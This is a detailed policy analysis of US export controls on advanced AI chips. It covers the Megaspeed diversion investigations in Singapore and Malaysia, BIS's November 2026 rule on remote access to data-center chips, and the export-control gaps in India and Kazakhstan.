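The Commerce Department started investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. It did not publicly confirm the investigation until November 16, 2026, in a joint statement with the Justice Department (Mint, *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*).

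Singapore's police and customs service began their own inquiry in February 2025 into whether several companies, including Megaspeed, had made false declarations when they bought servers. According to Financial Express's account of the ministry's later statement, investigators could establish that companies under investigation had bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, but not what happened to the servers after that.

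A year later, police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offense over the declarations, but that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. These findings do not establish whether the servers stayed in Malaysia, and Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

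BIS visited Megaspeed on June 24, 2025, with Singaporean police and with Huang present. The visit was a post-shipment verification, which checks whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be, and the ministry described it as voluntary. Officials could question Huang and look at what the company chose to show them, but they could not account for Megaspeed's chips from Singapore because the chips were in Malaysian and Indonesian data centers. Senator Cotton's letter says that US officials also found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. Those chips might have been waiting for electricity and cooling, or for shipment to China.

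Inspection findings also go out of date. Customs data show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after the visit. Nvidia had put the company on an internal "no sell" list that June. No one has publicly explained the November imports, but server makers may have delivered equipment from earlier orders, or sold the company chips they had already bought from Nvidia.

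Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had inspected Megaspeed's data centers several times and accounted for all the chips. On October 29, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had counted every one. Nvidia was better able than Singapore's police to count the chips because it could send engineers who knew the equipment, but it also had a commercial reason to find nothing wrong. Its inspectors also needed a complete list of the chips that should be there. If a server maker sold Megaspeed 1,000 chips that were not on Nvidia's list, the inspectors could find every listed chip without noticing that the other 1,000 were gone.

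Bloomberg's next finding suggests that something like this happened. On November 9, 2026 (the date given in LB.ua's *Bloomberg*, 2026), Bloomberg reported that about 50,000 chips Megaspeed had bought through a hardware partner were missing from the tally Nvidia gave Washington. That is more than a third of the 136,000 in the customs records. According to The Business Times' *Jensen Huang is gone. Nvidia’s controls still need explaining*, Nvidia later said it had found more equipment in other warehouses but would not say how many of the 50,000 chips this covered.

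Bloomberg compared two sets of records and showed that they disagreed. This means Nvidia's earlier assurances were much less reliable than they seemed. But Bloomberg could not show where the chips were, and it did not establish that anyone had broken the law.

Three days after Bloomberg's report, Megaspeed said it had hired an American law firm to make a complete inventory. That will be harder than it would have been in 2025, because Bridge Data Centres, a landlord owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, has since removed Megaspeed as a tenant, according to Tom's Hardware. Any chips that Megaspeed had there have probably moved.

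Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company spun off from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023, bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips for data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Singapore police were also investigating the company. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips were diverted, and Megaspeed said it complied with the law.

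Lawmakers have since asked Jensen Huang how Nvidia vetted Megaspeed. According to a committee summary reported in Infobae's *Los cinco puntos clave del testimonio de Jensen Huang en el Congreso* (2026), he testified on December 1 that he could not recall or did not know what checks Nvidia had made, how many chips it had sold Megaspeed or why it had stopped selling to the company. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that two days later he told senators that smugglers were getting restricted Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had not sold chips to anyone it thought would divert them.

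### Singapore prosecutes the lie to the supplier

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but its police can act if someone lied to get a chip. American server makers usually ask who will use their equipment, and a false answer can be fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

The first case began with an anonymous tip, not a request from the US government, according to The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia* (2025). Police charged three men on February 27, 2025. By November 2026 the case involved five people and six companies.

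| Accused | First charged | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei, Aaron Woon, Jenny Lim and three Aperia companies | Wei and Woon in February 2025, Lim in April 2026, the companies in July 2026 | They told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user |
| Li Ming and his company, Luxuriate Your Life | Li in February 2025, the company by July 2026 | Li told Supermicro that the company would keep the servers and lease them out |
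| Shi Bingzhe, Superphi and NJ Global Financial | November 2026 | The two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia with reason to suspect a link to crime |

No court has reached a verdict yet. Aperia denies wrongdoing, and its chief executive has pleaded not guilty. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the two companies bought the 917 servers in 41 transactions. The servers would contain about 7,300 chips if each had the usual eight. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) reports that police have barred the disposal of a house worth about 55 million Singapore dollars, which prosecutors say Wei bought partly with criminal proceeds.

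In March 2025, Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said investigators did not know whether Malaysia was the servers' final destination. Servers that Dell sold to Aperia were in Shanghai by January 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in RedState's *Dell Sold the Servers in Singapore* (2026), an opinion piece from a conservative outlet. A company there had listed them as collateral, and a person familiar with the sale matched the serial numbers. Their route from Singapore remains unknown.

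The charges do not name Megaspeed. The Wall Street Journal's sources say Li took part in Megaspeed's major decisions and was a central operator in a wider smuggling network, but prosecutors have not publicly alleged this. His lawyers declined to comment to the newspaper.

Fraud law gives an American end-user statement some force in a country that does not enforce American controls. It does not cover a buyer who answers truthfully or whose supplier never asks. If someone at the supplier knew where the servers were really going, the defense could also argue that the false statement deceived nobody. The police therefore need the supplier's emails and sales records, which are often in the United States.

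### Supermicro and the limited help from Washington

Singapore had trouble getting those records from Supermicro, the California company that made some of the servers. In July 2025, Singapore's police and state lawyers complained to US authorities that the company was cooperating only to a limited extent. From September, they repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI to help get the company to cooperate. On November 12, 2026, the home affairs ministry said it had so far received "limited information or assistance". The ministry did not say whether its questions about Supermicro concerned Megaspeed, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard.

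In March 2026, American prosecutors brought their own case, charging three people associated with Supermicro, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, with helping to smuggle servers to China through Southeast Asia and Taiwan. They accuse Liaw of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme that used a sham company in Southeast Asia, according to Fortune (2026). He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself. The case is one of six chip-smuggling investigations in which the United States had charged 17 people by November 2026, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*.

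Prosecutors may have held back evidence in 2025 to avoid alerting suspects or weakening their case. This is only a guess, and it would be a weaker excuse after March, when the charges were public.

Washington had also been slow to tell Singapore about Megaspeed. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Singapore says it first learned of American interest in the company on the day of the June visit, four months into its own inquiry. Police impounded Huang's passport that day, so they evidently thought the information was important.

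Tracing a server along this route requires records from at least three countries, so any one government can do its part properly and still not know where the server is. The American supplier has the serial number and the buyer's promises. Singapore can find out what the buyer told customs and who controlled it. Malaysia can check whether the crate arrived and may be able to tell whether it left.

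CoCom governments dealt with a simpler version of this problem by routinely sending one another copies of import certificates. Singapore and the United States had to ask for information case by case, and Pax Silica did not change that. Three days after Singapore's complaint, both governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, which proposes a working group on security and resilience. The group would fix a problem Singapore has had if it gave police in member countries a quick way to get sales records from each other's companies.

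### Malaysia controls exits but not entries

Malaysia, where Megaspeed had many of its chips, has not joined Pax Silica. In March 2025 its trade minister said that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, according to Fortune (2025). In July Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or re-export advanced American AI chips, or to move them through the country.

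Companies can still import the chips without a permit, so Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, could bring in as many as it liked and install them in rented data-center space. The trade ministry says it has never given Speedmatrix an export permit, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. If Speedmatrix has sent any of the covered chips abroad since July 2025, it has broken Malaysian law, whether or not the shipment also broke US law. Malaysia's permit rule goes further than Singapore's fraud cases, which depend on proving that someone lied.

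The permit rule does not cover shipments that left before July 2025, by which time Megaspeed had been importing chips for about two years. It also relies on exporters to describe their goods honestly. An exporter willing to label a server a storage chassis would not apply for a permit, so customs officers would have to notice the price or open the box to catch the shipment.

Requiring companies to register imports would help with this. If Malaysia knew how many chips Speedmatrix had brought in, it could ask to see that many. Without a register, its officials have to work backward from customs records, as Bloomberg did. They are now trying to find out whether Speedmatrix re-exported anything, and the ministry has said it may add more restrictions. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in November 2026, while the investigation was still under way, that there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware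 had left the country.

### Blacklisting a company after it has the chips

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, BIS's list of organizations that need a license for some or all items under US export controls. It also listed six companies linked to Megaspeed, including Speedmatrix and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. BIS will review license applications under a presumption of denial, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Alibaba disputes the listing and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US rules.

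By then, the department had been investigating Megaspeed for about two years. It had not added a company to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department and three others had wanted Megaspeed listed for months. Waiting can sometimes protect a criminal investigation, but secrecy does not explain much of this delay because Huang had known of American interest since the June 2025 visit.

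Listing Megaspeed makes it hard for the company to buy more chips, but it does not recover the 136,000 shown in customs records or stop people from carrying on the same business under another name. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that Megaspeed's team now runs Novagate Cloud, a company set up in 2025. Novagate, which describes itself as an Nvidia cloud partner, received at least $300 million of hardware containing Nvidia chips in Malaysia in the first five months of 2026. It did not respond to the newspaper.

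Nvidia's own list had a similar weakness. In April 2026, ten months after it stopped selling to Megaspeed, Nvidia asked the Commerce Department for permission to sell more than 40,000 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service, a Chinese company with ties to Megaspeed and Alice Huang. Dhar's *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* describes the application, which appears in documents that House lawmakers released in November.

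By then Washington was licensing the H200, an improved H100 with more memory, for sale in China. As of May 11, 2026, the department had approved more than 800,000 H200s and equivalent AMD chips for Chinese companies that year, including 75,000 for Alibaba. The possible loss of Megaspeed's older chips is therefore somewhat less serious than it would have seemed in 2024. But the Blackwells, more than half of the company's imports, are still off limits to China.

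## The November 2026 rule on renting out advanced chips

Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia because BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. The agency took that position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

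After the United States restricted chip sales to China, much of the demand moved to neighboring countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of the most advanced American AI chips.

Journalists documented several rentals besides Megaspeed's. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented Nvidia servers. In November 2025 it reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips that the telecoms company Indosat had bought for a data center in Indonesia. A month later the Financial Times reported that Tencent was the main user of about 15,000 Blackwell chips run by the Japanese company Datasection. Japan is a founding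 member of Pax Silica and belongs to Country Group A:5, so the practice was not confined to countries with weak export controls.

The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule had left some doubt about whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed a license to get advanced chips. On May 31, 2026, BIS took the small step of confirming that they did, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains. But data centers did not have to stop using the chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

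The larger step was the interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, in force since November 19, 2026. An interim final rule applies immediately, but the agency may revise it after public comments. Comments on this rule are due by January 19, 2027.

### Which data centers need a license

The rule's main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, regulates the supply of chips rather than the rental contract. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, or servers containing them, needs a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that gives, or will give, companies from Macau or Country Group D:5 access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. China matters most here, but D:5 also includes Russia, Iran and 19 other countries.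 No license exception applies, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

The threshold most likely applies to a data center's Chinese business as a whole, not to each customer. National Law Review describes the test as access provided to "companies", in the plural, and WilmerHale also reads it as a total for one data center or linked group. Other wording is less clear, since BIS refers at one point in its introduction to "an entity" and another National Law Review (2026) article refers to "a company". If a site rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese firms, their combined access is about 12.7 million TPP, which is over the limit, but on a per-customer reading neither firm would come close to it.

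BIS counts only the computing power that these customers can use, so a data center with 20,000 H100s can rent 500 of them to Chinese firms and stay under the threshold. If it rents 800 to those firms, its suppliers need a license for every advanced chip they send there, including chips for a local hospital. An operator that wants quick deliveries therefore has a reason to turn Chinese customers away or serve them from a separate site.

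The rule adds up access across "linked data centers", so a separate site helps only if it isn't linked to the others. Sites are linked if they share resources and workloads as one system, even if their only connection is digital. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would count them together.

A Chinese company could still rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. It would have trouble using all 7,500 to train one model, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly, and connecting them might turn the sites into linked data centers. But it could run separate experiments on them or use them to answer customers' questions. BIS also reads an older provision as requiring a license when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data center's computing power, so each operator would need at least 1,500 H100s to rent out 750 without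 one.

The rule also leaves out data centers in the United States. Chips in Virginia have not been exported, so National Law Review concludes that the rule's text does not cover renting them to a company in Shenzhen. The rule does cover data centers abroad, even if American companies own them.

### What 12 million TPP can train

National Law Review converted the threshold into numbers of chips:

| Hardware | TPP of one unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
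|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 (newer Blackwell) | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 rack with 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would have been about seven times the limit. The limit is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a license, and WilmerHale calls it notably low. In May 2025, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, but a cluster of 758 H100s uses only about one megawatt.

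It is still enough to train a capable model. If the chips ran for 90 days at 40 percent of their rated speed, they would perform

$$758 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations.}$$

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2024, is a useful comparison. It uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

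$$6 \times 37 \times 10^{9} \times 14.8 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

A cluster at the threshold could perform that many operations in a little over four months. V3 was competitive with leading American models when it came out, and a developer in late 2026 should get a better model from the same number of operations because training methods have improved. That model would probably be useful for programming and everyday questions but well behind the best of 2026. According to Kaplan, most of that year's Claude models took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, but their training runs could still have been up to 43 times as large as the 90-day run.

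A developer can also start from an existing model, which takes much less computing power. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, its reasoning model, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training favors the answers that succeed. The company reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the main runs used 512 H800s for about 280 hours. The H800 is a version of the H100 with the same TPP but slower connections between chips, so the cluster totaled about 8 million TPP. DeepSeek could have rented it under the new rule without anyone needing a license.

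The threshold is therefore much better at preventing Chinese developers from renting enough chips to train a leading model than at preventing them from improving their existing models. Like the AI Diffusion Rule's fixed threshold, it will also permit stronger models as training becomes more efficient.

### Checks on the customer's customers

A chip seller has to find out whom the data center serves. Suppose a server maker in Texas has an order from a data center operator in Johor, Malaysia. To show that it did not know of any restricted use, the maker must get information about the operator's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether people or companies in China, or elsewhere in D:5, directly or indirectly own or control any of the operator's customers. According to National Law Review, BIS included ownership to stop companies from avoiding the rule through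 spinoffs and restructurings.

If the operator can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows the chips are for a restricted use. The seller must then resolve the doubt before shipping or get a license, so it can no longer protect itself by asking few questions. The new checks still depend on what the operator reports, so an operator willing to lie about its customers could provide a list that raises no concerns.

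The rule also covers renting through an intermediary. If a Singaporean developer with no Chinese owners rents chips to train a model for a Chinese bank, that counts as access "for" the bank. BIS's explanation, as quoted by Holland & Knight, goes further and includes a customer that is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the administration now uses in place of "artificial intelligence".) Read literally, this could cover a European developer that rents chips in Malaysia and sells its chatbot to a carmaker in Shanghai. A data center would be unlikely to learn of such a sale unless it asked each developer for a list of clients.

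The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses the next video on TikTok or ranks products in an online shop, but the supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS considers recommender systems a smaller threat to national security, which is reasonable, but the chips that run them can also train language models. An operator that rents out whole servers often can't see what its customers run on them, so it may have to rely on their word that they are running only recommender systems.

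### When the use changes after delivery

A data center may start serving Chinese customers years after its chips arrive. Suppose the Johor operator buys 2,000 H100s to serve local companies, loses its largest customer in 2028 and offers to rent 1,000 of the chips to ByteDance. No chip moves, but BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a restricted one as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a license before ByteDance can start using them. This applies even if the operator bought the chips secondhand and had no part in importing them. The original seller must tell the buyer about the requirement at the time of the sale.

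Operators that were already renting "significant" computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule does not define "significant", but A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect the same threshold of 12 million TPP.

BIS cannot switch off chips in Johor, so it is relying on operators wanting to buy more. That should work well with a company that expects to order Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less well with one content to rent out its existing H100s until they wear out. BIS could also put such a company on the Entity List, which would make spare parts harder to get.

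A license may not be hard to obtain, because BIS reviews rentals case by case, whereas it reviews applications to sell Blackwells to companies in China under a presumption of denial. One argument for the difference is that an operator can cut off a customer who breaks the conditions, but nobody can recall a chip after it is sold to China. However, cutting off the customer would not recover a model it had already trained and downloaded.

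### Five countries, including a founder of Pax Silica

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries, regardless of who will use them. The commerce secretary can add other countries. This requirement mainly targets smuggling. If it had applied in 2024, a server maker would have had to name the end user to BIS before sending H100s to a company such as Aperia in Singapore, and American authorities could have investigated a false answer from the start.

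Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, signed the San Francisco Declaration on November 15, 2026. BIS's press release announcing the new rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), has the same date. Despite Singapore's membership, BIS took away the license-free access that Singaporean companies had before their country joined.

The treatment of other members makes this look stranger. According to A&O Shearman, BIS presumes that it will approve chips for most countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which include Kazakhstan and Qatar. Applications for Singapore get a case-by-case review with no such presumption, so on paper a Singaporean company starts from a worse position than a Kazakh one. BIS can defend this with evidence, since investigators have traced large numbers of servers through Singapore and Malaysia. But far fewer chips have gone to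 Kazakhstan, so investigators have had less to find there.

Case-by-case review does give the five governments a reason to improve their export controls and their coordination with BIS. According to National Law Review, BIS will consider how effective a country's controls are and how well it coordinates with BIS on enforcement. These are close to the conditions that the United States set for countries outside CoCom in the 1980s. Malaysia could point to its export permits and Singapore to its prosecutions. Singapore could also cite the Supermicro case to argue that poor coordination was partly Washington's fault.

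BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with penalties that include import restrictions, which would affect all their trade with the United States and not just their data centers.

The exception for American companies and their subsidiaries applies in all five countries. Microsoft can therefore fill a data center in Johor without waiting for BIS, while a nearby Malaysian competitor has to apply. Local governments are likely to resent this commercial advantage. The exception does give BIS a record of American companies' chips, because the supplier must file a monthly report that names the parties and their ultimate parents and gives the product, its TPP, the quantity, the date and the final destination.

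National Law Review describes the exception as applying if the ultimate consignee *or* the end user is American, whereas the UAE's list requires both to have approval. If BIS applied the "or" literally, an American company might take delivery in Singapore for a local end user that would otherwise need a license. BIS probably did not intend that, and an exporter would be unwise to rely on the literal reading without asking BIS.

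Smugglers may also move to another country. A trading company that can no longer easily get H100s in Singapore could open an office in the Philippines, which belongs to Pax Silica but is not on the list. BIS can add the Philippines, but only after it notices the move.

### Why the rule affects Israeli chip designers

A Chinese company that can't buy or rent enough Nvidia chips might design its own and have a foreign foundry make them. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese designer Sophgo after a chip TSMC had made for it turned out to match one inside a Huawei AI processor. The new rule tightens the controls on foundries, which creates a problem for Israel, another founder of Pax Silica.

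Since early 2025, BIS has required foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-center chip unless they can show otherwise. They can usually do so by relying on the designer's status. BIS approves some designers by name, and others count as "authorized" based largely on where they are headquartered. For other designers, the foundry or a trusted packaging company could sometimes attest that the finished chip was too small to be restricted. The November rule removes or narrows several of these options for designers from the D groups and the five newly listed countries.

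The rule also requires a foundry or packaging company to get a license before shipping a restricted chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. A designer can be authorized only if its headquarters is in Taiwan or a country in group A:1 or A:5, according to Holland & Knight. Israel is in neither group. If an Israeli start-up has TSMC make its AI chip, TSMC now needs a license to ship the chips even to a customer in Germany, unless BIS has already approved the start-up. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers without that approval.

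Chip design is Israel's main contribution to the coalition. The provision applies to Israeli designers only because Israel is absent from two lists, and it requires no finding that any of them has helped China. BIS could fix most of the problem by approving reputable Israeli designers quickly, but a start-up may struggle to keep a customer or a production slot while it waits for approval.

### Does BIS have the authority?

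BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale questions whether the Act lets BIS regulate a service that a Malaysian company sells to a Chinese one. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the law to remote access through cloud services, apparently because it thought it lacked this power. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*) by 369 votes to 22 (Introl, *BIS Export Policy Shift*). It has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

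The doubts are weakest for new shipments. A chip leaving Texas is plainly an export, and BIS has often made licenses depend on what the buyer will do with an item. BIS also has a reasonable argument about chips whose use changes after delivery, because its regulations already count a change of use as an in-country transfer.

BIS's position is much weaker when the rental arrangement hasn't changed. If an operator in Malaysia has been renting 2,000 H100s to the same Chinese company since 2024, there is no new export, no transfer and no change of use. BIS says the operator needs a license within 90 days, but WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the license would lift. A court might never settle the question, because the 2018 act exempts BIS's decisions from most judicial review that applies to federal agencies.

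BIS also claims that some past rentals broke its existing rules. Since November 2023, those rules have required a license for advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this requirement has always covered chips in a third country if the Chinese company bought them, even indirectly, or used more than half of the data center's computing power. It advises companies in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions "contestable", and National Law Review mocks them.

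If BIS is right, Alibaba's subsidiary Apex might count as an indirect purchaser, because it seems to have paid the full price of the hardware it rented from Megaspeed. But BIS's claim is hard to reconcile with 17 years of advice that computing services were outside the rules. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that a company following that advice had willfully broken the rules.

### A rule written by other departments

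The press release says that BIS's rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department under secretary, called this unprecedented and thought it might indicate a breakdown in coordination, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*, which summarizes a South China Morning Post report. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, nevertheless issued the rule in his own name.

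The wording followed months of dispute between Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whose department includes BIS. They had also disagreed in public over whether to blacklist Megaspeed. President Trump said Lutnick might have delayed that decision to avoid worsening relations with China.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The scandal may explain why the rule came out in November, but officials were already working on it in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*, well before Bloomberg reported the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's tally.

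Businesses have until January to ask for changes. Holland & Knight expects significant new compliance costs throughout the industry, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the 12 million TPP threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. A per-customer threshold would be an obvious request from data-center operators. It would let a site rent 750 H100s to each of 20 Chinese companies, 15,000 in all, without a license.

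The disagreement over who wanted the rule matters because BIS officials have so much discretion in applying it. They will decide which rentals to license, how quickly to approve Israeli designers and whether Singapore's enforcement is good enough. If Lutnick's department remains less enthusiastic about the rule than the Treasury, it could approve most applications without changing the regulation.

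## India and Kazakhstan: members that trade with Russia and China

India and Kazakhstan were not among the five countries that the November 2026 rule named as having a high risk of diversion. Both belong to Pax Silica, and both kept trading with Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, when the United States and its allies stopped selling Russia most advanced electronics. An Indian company can usually buy H100s without a US license because India is in Country Group A:5, while a Kazakh company needs one because Kazakhstan is in D:1. Yet the best-documented shipments of AI servers to Russia came from India.

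### Engineers from India, uranium from Kazakhstan

India signed the Pax Silica Declaration in February 2026. It had objected to its place in Tier 2 of the AI Diffusion Rule, which seemed to imply that India should stay a generation behind the leading countries. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists India's contributions to Pax Silica as engineering talent and a growing capacity to process minerals. The council also wants an agreement that would let skilled workers move easily among members. This would help chip plants that cannot find enough engineers but spread know-how to countries that may not restrict where those engineers work next.

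Kazakhstan signed in June 2026 and mainly offers raw materials. It mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of what American civilian reactor operators received, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). A planned plant would produce 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors. The country also lies on the Middle Corridor, a trade route between East Asia and Europe that avoids Russia. Cargo on the route grew from 0.8 million to 4.5 million tons in seven years, according to Steptoe's *Central Asia's Growing Role In US Critical Minerals Strategy* (2026).

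Kazakhstan's admission matters for export controls mainly because its government wants to build large data centers, from which AI chips could leak. It would matter little if the country supplied only minerals. When Kazakhstan joined, its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, said he expected technology transfer and investment in high-tech industries, including semiconductors, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative*.

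### Do their own laws cover an Nvidia chip?

| | India | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| Main export-control law | Foreign Trade Act of 1992, with a control list called SCOMET | 2022 law on the control of "specific goods" |
| Multilateral regimes | Wassenaar Arrangement, Missile Technology Control Regime, Australia Group | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| US license needed for an H100 | Usually not | Yes |
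| Customs union with Russia | No | Yes |

India's Foreign Trade Act treats any goods taken out of the country as exports, wherever they were made. An Indian company therefore needs a license to send a foreign-made chip abroad if the chip is on India's SCOMET control list. Kazakhstan's law covers re-export and transit as well as ordinary exports. On paper, both governments can control foreign goods that pass through their territory.

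The control lists are the weaker part of both countries' systems. Both base their lists for this kind of equipment largely on that of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the multilateral regime for arms and goods with military uses, though only India is a member. Wassenaar has no equivalent of the American threshold of 4,800 TPP, and it is unlikely to adopt one because Russia is a member and every decision requires consensus. An older Wassenaar entry covers powerful computers, but it measures only their performance on the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific simulations. A server with eight H100s may exceed the entry's limit, but a single H100 probably doesn't.

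Neither India nor Kazakhstan has adopted the American sanctions on Russia into its own law. India enforces only sanctions approved by the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. An Indian trader who sends H100s to Moscow breaks US law but may not break Indian law.

We can infer little about this risk from the number of regimes a country belongs to. India belongs to three of the four, and Kazakhstan belongs only to the one that covers nuclear goods.

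### A pharmaceutical company's servers

In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, had sent 1,111 Dell servers worth about $300 million to Russia between April and August of that year. Bloomberg relied on trade records from the data companies ImportGenius and NBD, which identified the servers as Dell's PowerEdge XE9680, a model that holds eight processors such as Nvidia's H100 or AMD's MI300X. The buyers were two Russian trading companies, Main Chain and I.S LLC. Import records suggested that servers of this model had reached India from Malaysia.

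The price supports the description. The servers cost about $270,000 each, close to the $264,108 declared for each "storage chassis" that went from Malaysia to Shanghai in 2025. If every server had its full eight processors, the shipments contained

$$1{,}111 \times 8 = 8{,}888 \text{ chips.}$$

If these were H100s and one Russian organization connected them all, they could perform about $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 90 days at 40 percent of their rated speed. That is roughly eight times what DeepSeek needed to train V3. The figure is an upper estimate of what Russia gained, because trade records do not show who ended up using the servers or whether anyone put them in the same building.

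Dell and Nvidia said they require customers and resellers to comply with US export rules. Within days of the report, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Shreya, one of 19 Indian companies among nearly 400 targets worldwide. The Indian foreign ministry replied that, to its understanding, the companies were "not in violation of Indian laws", and that it was working with other departments to explain export controls to Indian businesses.

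The ministry may have been right, which would be worse for the coalition than if it were wrong. If a server with eight H100s exceeds the limit in India's export-control list, Shreya needed an Indian license, and the government should have been able to say whether Shreya had one. If the server is under the limit, India had no law to enforce.

Sanctions made it hard for Shreya to deal with American banks and suppliers but did not bring back the servers. Sanctions also work only against companies that investigators have already identified. Joining Pax Silica has not obliged India to require licenses for such exports.

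Bloomberg reported separately in October 2024 that India had become Russia's second-largest supplier of restricted technology, after China. India's exports of this wider range of goods, which included microchips and machine tools, reached $95 million in July 2024. Shreya's server shipments averaged $60 million a month, so one company could account for much of the trade if both figures counted the same goods. The rest was probably ordinary electronics and machinery. That trade matters for Russia's weapons production, but it does not show that AI chips were leaking through many Indian companies.

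Washington put more public pressure on India over oil. In August 2025 it added a 25 percent tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian crude, then removed it in February 2026 as part of a trade agreement. India joined Pax Silica two weeks later.

### Kazakhstan's open border with Russia

Kazakhstan belongs to the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union with Russia, Belarus, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan whose members have removed customs checks on trade with one another. Kazakhstan's border with Russia is about 7,600 kilometers long. Once goods have lawfully entered Kazakhstan, moving them to Russia costs little more than the fuel. Goods on the control list may still need a Kazakh export license, but there is no routine customs inspection to check for one.

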